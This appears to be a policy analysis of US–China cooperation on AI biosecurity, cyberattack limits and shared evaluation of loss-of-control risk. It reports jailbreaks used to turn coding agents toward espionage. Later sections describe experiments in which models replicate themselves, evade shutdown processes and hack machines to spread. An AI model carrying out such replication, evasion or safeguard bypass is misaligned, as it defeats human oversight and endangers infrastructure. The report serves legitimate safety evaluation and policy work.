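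These assessments differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns whether a model *could* help, and a cautious company will answer yes before any trial proves it. Active Site measured whether untrained people succeeded with models that were a year older. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, criticised the evidence Anthropic had published for its CB-2 decision for depending on tests that need a great deal of human work.

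Another disagreement is about how much a digital design matters on its own. An annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an article arguing that real-world testing and delivery are still the biggest obstacles, even though AI can lower some barriers. That is reassuring about armies, which want predictable weapons, but less so about a pathogen that spreads from person to person, because its user would hardly need a delivery system.

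Some people have already tried to misuse AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. NTI adds that Google described one user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. NTI also describes a case in which Claude supplied information because the request concerned weakening a pathogen, which is a normal part of vaccine research. Neither company could know for certain what its users intended, and an agreement between governments would not change that.

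### What the two countries could do together

The oldest proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which has little to do with the AI models themselves. A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes and ships it. Screening means comparing each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason to want it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have included Chinese firms. But screening costs money, and a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. If only one country required screening, a malicious customer could order from the other.

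The proposal is therefore for both governments to make screening mandatory and agree on which sequences count as dangerous, what proof of identity a customer must give, and how long companies keep their records. Screening works whichever model an attacker has used, including an open-weight one that nobody can withdraw. It is less reliable against a new design that resembles nothing in the database. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on their own machines, so a common rule would have to cover the makers of those machines.

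Stronger screening of DNA orders already has support in both China and the United States. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a paper from the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls for it and reports that safeguards failed in both American and Chinese models. The paper cites a public letter in which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for mandatory screening. It is hard to think of another safety measure that a Chinese state laboratory and the leading American AI companies have both requested so specifically.

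Another proposal is a shared threshold for dangerous ability, so that "a model that could help make a biological weapon" means the same thing in both countries. The phrase does not yet have a consistent meaning even within one country. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that developers and policymakers have not clearly and consistently defined the most dangerous abilities. Turner reports that OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory project with three harmless organisms, and admitted that it had no threshold for what result should cause concern.

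A usable threshold would have to specify who receives the help, what they could do without the model, and how large an improvement counts. Anthropic's two levels are a reasonable starting point because they distinguish novices from experts. Governments would then decide what a developer must do when its model reaches each level, and someone other than the developer would have to confirm whether it has.

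A threshold set too low also restricts harmless questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced by about 85% how often biology questions made the system switch to a weaker model. Many of those questions had been ordinary ones about health or schoolwork. If a treaty brought the old filters back, doctors and drug companies would complain to both Chinese and American officials.

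Open-weight models and design tools need different safeguards, because a filter on a company's servers does nothing once people run the model on their own computers. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. A determined expert with the right data could train some of that knowledge back in, so exclusion makes misuse harder but not impossible. The two governments could also agree to require developers to test, before releasing a model's weights, how dangerous it becomes after such retraining. For the riskiest design tools, they could ask developers to keep the model on their own servers and give access to verified researchers.

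This would constrain China more at first, since its leading AI companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models and Beijing promotes open models abroad. But an American group could also publish a dangerous design tool. A rule covering only biology is more likely to appeal to Beijing than a general limit on open weights, which it would probably see as an attempt to slow its industry.

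The remaining proposal is that the two countries' specialists exchange test methods. They could agree on how to run a trial with novices, how many participants it needs, and how to test whether safeguards hold. *BioTIER* (2026) is a set of questions for checking whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. It refers to a June 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI that works towards a common standard for such checks. American and Chinese testers could adopt one standard and compare scores. This would fit Bessent's stated aim of exchanging best practices on testing before release, and it needs no new treaty.

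### Positions in Washington and Beijing

Trump has made the most ambitious official offer. At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, he announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not explain how the system would work. It might search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, to help investigators decide where to look. Its findings alone would seldom show whether a programme existed, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can buy the same equipment. As with missile warnings, most alarms would be false because the event they are meant to detect is very rare.

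The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposes that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, because each supplier otherwise sees only its own orders. It assigns a government centre to evaluate leading AI models for biological and other security risks. The plan presents these measures as domestic policy and does not suggest carrying them out with China.

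The Chinese text closest to these is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second added that extremists and terrorists could get such knowledge from AI systems and so defeat existing controls. The framework is guidance, not law. It lists biological weapons alongside other kinds and does not propose a joint programme. But its description of the threat is close enough to the American one that officials could start from it without first arguing over whether the threat exists.

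The two governments have taken opposite sides on verifying compliance with the Convention for a generation. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. China still calls for a legally binding protocol with verification. Trump's offer therefore moved Washington towards a goal that Beijing says it shares. However, Beijing wants all members to negotiate the inspections, and it would be wary of an AI system that Americans built and controlled.

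The November 2026 readouts do not mention biological weapons, and the September texts on the AI Dialogue refer only to risks and benefits in general. Neither government has publicly proposed biology to the other as the next topic.

### A joint text from 2021

American and Chinese experts have already agreed on one biosecurity document without their governments. In July 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists*. The guidelines grew out of a proposal by China and Pakistan for a code of conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention. Their ten principles ask scientists and their institutions to consider how others might misuse their research, manage risk throughout a project, train staff, and think about possible harm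 before publishing.

The guidelines are voluntary and do not mention AI models. China promoted them at the Convention's 2022 review conference, but the members did not endorse them. They are useful for a new agreement mainly because they address the same people it would. Their principle about managing risk throughout a project could easily become a rule that the developers of a design tool assess its risks before release. The scientists who negotiated the guidelines also know one another, and both governments could ask them for advice.

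### Can they cooperate while accusing each other?

The two governments have accused each other of causing the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2025 the White House published a web page attributing it to a laboratory leak in Wuhan, and the same month China suggested in a white paper that the virus may have appeared earlier in the United States. In his UN speech, Trump blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic just before he made his offer. In 2022 China was the only member of the UN Security Council to vote with Russia for an investigation of American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. CGSR notes that Washington has concerns about China's compliance with the Convention.

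NTI describes how this could get worse. Leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's intentions, and suspicion in one area spreads to others. If American politicians promise to lock China out of the most powerful AI, Beijing may wonder how Washington plans to use that advantage in biology, and may expand its own defensive research. Defensive research on pathogens looks much like offensive research, so Washington would have more reason to suspect Beijing.

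Supporters can answer that screening DNA orders does not require the two countries to agree on where COVID-19 came from. The Tianjin guidelines are some evidence for this, since experts finished them two months after President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin. But those experts were academics, who risked little by agreeing. Officials would find it harder, and it seems wise to leave laboratory visits and the sharing of virus samples out of a first agreement, because either subject would revive the dispute over the virus's origin.

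### The Soviet precedent

A sceptic can point out that the last time the United States relied on a promise about biological weapons, the Soviet Union broke it almost from the start. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet in the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, as part of a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected to Britain and described the programme.

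The Convention gives its members few ways to respond to a suspected violation. They can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto an investigation. A new American–Chinese pledge not to use AI for biological weapons would have the same weakness. Both states have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so the pledge would add almost nothing that either could enforce.

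The practical proposals depend much less on trust. If China required screening but secretly exempted a military laboratory, the exemption would be a serious breach, but terrorists would still find it harder to buy dangerous DNA from Chinese companies. The United States would be safer and would have given up no defence in return. Screening is also easier to check than a secret programme. Under agreed rules, each country could send test orders to suppliers in the other and see whether those suppliers blocked them. These tests would not reveal another secret programme like Biopreparat, and officials should not suggest that they could.

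### Could a shared test teach the attack?

A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains hard questions about building one, along with the correct answers, so anyone who receives the test also learns which problems matter most. OpenAI withheld the details of its experts' search for new threats because it judged that publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Sharing the results of safeguard tests carries a similar risk, since a record of every prompt that got past a filter would help anyone trying to get past it.

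China and the United States both have excellent virologists, so a shared test is more likely to do harm by leaking to someone with fewer resources. It could also show a rival military what the other side considers possible. Specialists can reduce both dangers by exchanging procedures and scores, and by using harmless substitutes, as Active Site did. Each country could write its own secret questions to a common standard.

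Researchers from the United States, Europe and China have already helped to develop SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders. It uses encryption so that suppliers can check orders without seeing the full list of dangerous sequences or revealing the orders to the list's operators. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some screening software missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and they left the sensitive details with an organisation that decides who may see them. An American–Chinese exchange could follow the same steps, with suppliers in both countries receiving a fix before the weakness is made public.

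## The case for limits on AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure

The main biological threat comes from terrorists, but the United States and China are themselves among the most capable cyberattackers. Supporters of a cyber agreement want each government to promise not to use AI to attack the other's power, water, hospital and financial systems. They also want each to act against groups that launch such attacks from its territory.

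Both countries would gain from such limits, because they run much of the same software and trade in the same markets. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware, which Washington later blamed on North Korea, disrupted hospitals in Britain and card payments at petrol stations in China. In November 2023 criminals attacked the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The attack disrupted the market for US government bonds because the firm could not settle some of its trades normally.

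AI also makes it more likely that a government will mistake spying or crime for preparation for war, because it lets a small group enter many networks at once.

Curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American agenda before Xi's September visit, according to a Nikkei report relayed in TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (2026). Washington floated the modest idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that helps prevent attacks, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. That would leave both governments free to attack. The September texts contain neither this idea nor a promise of restraint.

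### Four things that "cyberattack" can mean

An agreement almost certainly could not ban espionage, which means copying information while the system keeps running. Both governments depend on it, and the victim of successful spying doesn't know there is anything to protest. In 2015, after hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the American government's personnel office, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that you had to salute the Chinese for it and that the United States would have done the same. Some espionage is useful to both countries, since a government that can see its rival is not preparing for war has less reason to panic.

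Pre-positioning means gaining access to a network and leaving that access unused until a crisis. Its first steps look the same as spying, so a general ban would be very hard to apply. But a water utility's control systems hold few secrets, so an intruder there is probably preparing to interfere with the water supply. A ban limited to such systems is at least conceivable.

Disruption means stopping or damaging a service. It is the easiest of the four to prohibit, because the victim notices and because both governments have already accepted the principle at the United Nations.

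No government ordered the remaining attacks. Criminals carry out most of them, and runaway AI agents now carry out some, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A promise of restraint between states does not address these attacks, but a duty to investigate and help would, without requiring either government to give up a weapon. Criminals can be hard to separate from the state, however. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, showed private hackers selling stolen data to police and intelligence agencies.

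### What AI can now do

The best-documented use of AI in a real cyber operation is an espionage campaign from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers tricked its programming tool Claude Code into helping them attack about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report does not include the technical evidence outsiders would need to check this.

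People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything. The hackers stole information, and there is no sign that they tried to shut anything down.

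Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude.

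Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so readers might discount the comparison with Claude. But others have found the same rapid progress in open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was about as capable in cyber operations as a closed model released four months earlier. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, then outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on the cyber index of the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

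Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The summer range comes from two kinds of test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI used a different test on a newer model, so its higher figure does not mean the gap has widened since the summer.

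If a gap of six to seven months holds, by about the summer of 2027 criminals will be able to download models with the cyber abilities of today's best public ones and use them cheaply. A long attempt on the simulated network cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with each of two older closed models.

These tests are better evidence about whether AI can break into networks than about whether it can cause blackouts. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and damaging a power station usually takes knowledge of its particular equipment. But hospitals and utilities are often slow to install security updates. A report listed among Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* publications found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers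 have much more time to exploit a flaw when an organisation takes months to update.

The same models help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but this only helps if defenders repair the flaws in time. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep such abilities from attackers. If he is right, a promise by the leading AI companies to police themselves comes too late to contain these abilities, and governments will also have to go after the attackers.

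### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

An earlier cyber agreement between the two countries had a measurable result. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, such as reading a foreign ministry's email or stealing a fighter jet design for the air force. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and set up ministerial talks on cybercrime with a hotline.

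Washington had applied pressure first. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions. According to the New York Times, negotiators had also discussed a promise not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. Supporters of limits want nearly the same promise now. But the final text only welcomed a UN report containing a weaker norm.

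In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that hacking by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had dropped by about 90% in two years, based on 262 intrusions it had examined. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure had all contributed. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first of them the next day.

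The improvement did not last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese hacking of American companies had continued, and in December US prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. Some of the earlier fall may also have occurred because hacking work moved from the army to the ministry's more careful hackers, and American companies probably detected a smaller share of it.

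The agreement probably helped for a year or two, though we cannot separate its effect from that of the threatened sanctions. Private security companies could watch for violations because the thieves kept breaking into their customers' networks. A new promise not to cause blackouts might lack that kind of monitoring, and it might appear to work for years only because neither side had a reason to cause one.

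### The UN norm and its gaps

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. The norms also call on states not to knowingly let attackers use their territory, and to respond to requests for help from a country whose infrastructure is under attack. That December the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow the norms, and in 2021 all of them endorsed the norms again.

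The norms are voluntary. The one on infrastructure also covers only activity contrary to a state's "obligations under international law", and governments disagree about how that law applies to cyberspace. China has long worried that spelling out how the laws of war apply would legitimise fighting there. The norm also did not prevent an early violation. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, an attack that Western governments later attributed to Russia's military intelligence service.

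The norm has another gap, which matters more for the United States and China. A state that breaks into a power company's network and waits has not damaged anything or impaired service. Even if Washington proved everything it says about Chinese intrusions, Beijing could still argue that it had kept to the norm's wording.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft first described a hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon and linked it to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States, and had stayed in some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded from its targets and behaviour that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Nobody has publicly tied a blackout or water failure to the group.

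The group hid its traffic by sending it through hacked home and office routers, many of them in the United States. The FBI obtained a court order and removed the malware from hundreds of these routers, which disrupted the group but did not stop it. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that China still has dormant access to American infrastructure and that attempts to deter it have failed.

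Beijing denies this. In three reports in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an invention of American intelligence agencies and suggested that the evidence pointed to a criminal ransomware group. But in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission.

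### China's accusations against American agencies

China has made similar accusations. In 2022 it accused the National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacking the systems of the Asian Winter Games, along with energy, transport, water and telecommunications organisations in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had used 42 tools against the centre that keeps China's standard time, and warned that an attack there could disrupt finance, power and communications.

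Outsiders cannot confirm most of these claims, because China published only part of its evidence. The general picture is plausible, though. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA showed that the agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid as a warning. The United States has probably entered Chinese infrastructure networks as well, so a ban on pre-positioning would likely require both countries to withdraw from networks they are already in.

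### What a text could contain

The options range from repeating what both governments have already accepted to limits that would change what their hackers do.

| Possible text | What each government would promise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN norm, restated for AI | not to damage critical infrastructure, with or without AI | allows dormant access |
| Peacetime pledge | not to disrupt civilian services outside an armed conflict | ends when a war starts |
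| Protected list | to leave certain sectors alone, even in war | some sectors also serve the armed forces |
| Ban on dormant access | to stay out of the control systems of civilian utilities | violations are hard to find |
| Limits on AI agents | to have a person approve any disruptive step | the victim cannot see who approved it |
| Duty to help | to investigate and stop attacks from its territory | depends on goodwill |

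Negotiators could draft the weakest version quickly. It might read: "Neither side will conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, including by means of AI, that disrupts civilian critical infrastructure." This combines the UN norm with the wording of the 2015 agreement but leaves out the reference to international law, so the two sides would not have to settle their legal argument first.

A list of protected sectors would be clearer, but it has to be short. In June 2021, after criminals in Russia shut down a major American fuel pipeline, Biden gave Putin a list of sixteen sectors that should be off limits. The official American list of critical sectors also has sixteen entries, including commercial buildings and defence factories, and no military would promise to spare all of those. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of a ransomware gang at Washington's request, but its invasion of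 Ukraine then ended the cooperation.

Hospitals are the natural place to start, since the laws of war already protect them and shutting one down has almost no military value. Drinking water is a good second choice. Finance is promising because both countries depend on the same payment systems. In 2017, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the G20 countries promise not to tamper with financial data. Power is the hardest of the four to agree on because the same grid often supplies a naval base and the town around it.

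The text could set deadlines for responding to attacks by criminals and runaway agents. If Washington sent Beijing the address of a server that was attacking an American hospital, Chinese police might have a day to disconnect it and a week to report what they found, and the same would apply in reverse. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial channel between the two countries, wants a more ambitious joint framework for monitoring AI agents in real time to head off attacks, according to TNW. The companies that host the models could see much of the agents' activity, but sharing that information would expose their customers' business. Nobody could monitor a model that criminals run on their own computers.

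### Can the victim tell who did it?

Critics say that a promise is useless if the victim cannot prove who broke it. To identify an attacker, a process called attribution, investigators combine traces such as reused code and rented servers with secret intelligence. A government then has to decide whether to make an accusation. The FBI took less than four weeks to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, malware that caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Attackers can also plant false clues, as Russian hackers did when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics with code that partly resembled North Korea's.

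AI could make attribution harder or easier. If many groups use the same open-weight model, their code may look alike and show fewer of their personal habits. But a hacker who uses a company's hosted model leaves a record there. Anthropic took about ten days to map the 2025 campaign after noticing it. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less reason to use hosted ones, and investigators will have fewer of those records.

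Supporters can reply that governments do not need courtroom proof. Obama raised commercial theft with Xi on the basis of intelligence that he never fully published, and threatened sanctions. A duty to help would also reduce how much the victim has to prove, because it would only have to show where an attack is coming from, not who ordered it. This would work well against careless criminals but poorly against a skilled state. Volt Typhoon's traffic often reached its American victims from American routers, so Washington would have had no Chinese server to name in a request to Beijing.

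### The option both militaries want in a war over Taiwan

A more serious objection is that both armed forces want to be able to attack infrastructure. If China tried to take Taiwan, it could slow an American response by disrupting ports, railways and communications, and might hope that blackouts would turn the American public against the war. The United States would have similar reasons to disrupt the power and transport supplying an invasion force. Neither side would give up these options for a promise it could not check. Ferren and colleagues recommend more offensive operations against Chinese hackers and the networks they use, along with sanctions and stronger defences.

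A peacetime pledge avoids most of this conflict because it does not limit what happens once a war begins. It would still cover the weeks of tension before a war, when an unexplained blackout could do the most harm. But a military cannot easily attack a power grid on the first day of a war unless it has already broken in, so commanders will want to keep their dormant access even if they accept the pledge. The pledge would then restrict the use of a weapon that both sides kept preparing, as many nuclear weapons agreements have done.

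Dormant access is less stable than a missile in a silo, though, because it stops working when the victim finds it, and AI is making it easier to find. A commander who expects to lose access next week has a reason to use it this week. This seems the best argument for including pre-positioning in a later agreement, even though that is the hardest part to negotiate. The two sides might begin with hospitals and water systems, where dormant access gives them the least military advantage.

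The defensive measures that Ferren and colleagues propose are compatible with an agreement. Software companies would be liable for insecure products, and critical sectors would have to meet minimum security standards, which would help against criminals whatever Beijing promised. An agreement would need some careful drafting to allow the group's proposed offensive measures. A text that protected "civilian networks" in general might forbid the United States to shut down servers that Chinese hackers had rented from an ordinary company.

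Bessent prefers to rely on the American lead in AI. After the Shenzhen summit, he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, AsiaOne reported. The lead helps defenders, who can look for flaws with better models than most attackers have. But the United States leads by months, and a utility may take longer than that to replace old equipment.

### Does the rule need to mention AI?

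As with nuclear command systems, the ban itself should cover disruption by any means. If it covered only attacks that used AI, an accused government could deny using AI, and the victim could seldom prove otherwise. Critics could ask why an agreement with such a broad ban needs to mention AI at all.

One argument for new limits is that AI creates problems the older norms did not cover. An AI agent may go beyond its orders, so a government could break its promise without meaning to. An agreement could therefore require a person to approve each disruptive step, and require operators to limit which networks an agent may enter and keep a reliable way to stop it. In the 2025 campaign, people approved the main steps in minutes, which shows that human approval is practical even when hackers are working quickly, but also that it can provide little control.

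The other answer concerns AI developers, whom the UN norms do not mention. The two governments could require them to test a model's cyber abilities before release, watch for misuse of the models they host, and warn the other country's companies about attacks in progress. For open-weight models, most safeguards have to be applied before release. Beijing has its own reason to care about this, because a criminal could use a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital. American delegates have warned Chinese officials not to count on the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, to protect them from AI.

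## The case for shared evaluation of loss-of-control risk

Limits on cyberattacks would take away an option that both armed forces value, but neither government wants an AI system that its own people cannot control. Some experts would therefore start with the risk of losing control, and have the two countries establish the facts together before negotiating. American, British and Chinese researchers have all tested how close today's systems are to escaping control. Their published results seem to conflict, which lets officials pick whichever one suits them.

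*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that research on managing AI's risks often benefits competitors equally, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes took part as individuals, as did two from a Chinese state research academy, but nobody from the American government is listed.

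Bessent's promise to exchange testing practices is the closest the two governments have come to shared evaluation. After the New York talks, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities despite the mistrust.

### What a replication test measures

Nobody can safely let an AI system escape to find out whether people could get it back. Testers look instead for the abilities that an escaping system would need. Autonomous replication is an important one, because people cannot stop a system with many copies in one place and would have to find and disable every copy. It breaks down into four steps:

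- Obtaining computing power. The system rents a server, which may require money and an identity check, or breaks into somebody else's.
- Copying the model. A large model's parameters can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The system has to move them, along with the program that lets the model act, and get everything working on a machine that may lack the right software.
- Staying in operation. The copy has to recover from crashes, keep its access to the machine and escape notice.
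- Avoiding shutdown. The system notices that someone is switching it off and moves elsewhere first.

A test can measure whether a system is able to carry out these steps when told to, or whether it would try them unasked. Most published figures measure whether it can do them when told to.

### The experiments so far

In December 2024, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They gave each model control of a computer and told it to replicate itself on the same machine. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine of ten. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible software conflict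 and shut down its own model. The team also described a system that copied itself to survive a shutdown, but only after the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the model to replicate.

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported a larger and harder test in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They had 32 models try ten times each to copy themselves to a second virtual machine. The system had to log in with credentials from its instructions, move its files, identify missing software and start the copy within two hours (40 minutes for smaller models). Eleven of the 32 managed it at least once, and the best did so in seven of its ten trials. One successful model was small enough to run on a personal computer. The team mainly chose open-weight models because a hosted model cannot really copy itself.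 OpenAI, for example, can turn off a copied agent that still sends its questions to OpenAI's servers.

RepliBench, from Britain's AI Security Institute, consists of 20 evaluations of separate skills an AI model would need to replicate itself, such as passing the identity check at a financial service or buying time on a cloud provider's computers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that point, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

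In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran each model as a service on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. The model was told to keep the service available, and its instructions did not mention replication. The process also removed any new copies started in the same place, so the model could escape only by setting up a separate copy elsewhere in the cluster. Of the 21 model variants, 14 never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 escaped in 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three copies in 80% of its trials but escaped in only 20%, so it often used up computing power without solving the problem. The report came out in February 2026, but none of the models in this experiment was newer than May 2025.

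The newest results, from May 2026, are considerably more worrying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), written for the American non-profit Palisade Research, describes tests in which an AI system had to break into another computer without being given login details, copy a model there and start it running. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude and GPT have no access to their own parameters, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Their success rates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, an open-weight model given one instruction on a computer in Canada copied itself through machines in the United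 States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

Palisade deliberately chose easy target machines, each with a single simple weakness and no defences, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-run network. But developers have since released much stronger models, and the figures from 2024 and 2025 are now mainly of historical interest.

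| Step | Fudan, 2025 | RepliBench | Shanghai, 2026 | Palisade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computing power | login supplied | tested, including money and identity checks | access supplied | tested by break-in |
| Copying the model | tested in full | tested as separate tasks | tested within one cluster | tested in full |
| Staying in operation | copy had to answer once | tested as separate tasks | tested against repeated removal | copy had to answer |
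| Avoiding shutdown | separate scenario | no separate score | main purpose of the test | not tested |

### Why Fudan and RepliBench seem to disagree

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) scored both sets of experiments on the quality of their methods. It rated Fudan's 2025 study as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and the RepliBench study as weak evidence that they cannot, and concluded that the question was open. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it missed Palisade's experiment.

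Much of the disagreement comes from what the testers supplied. The Fudan testers gave their systems the login for the second machine, which made the task easier, while a large part of RepliBench tests whether a system can get access to such a machine itself.

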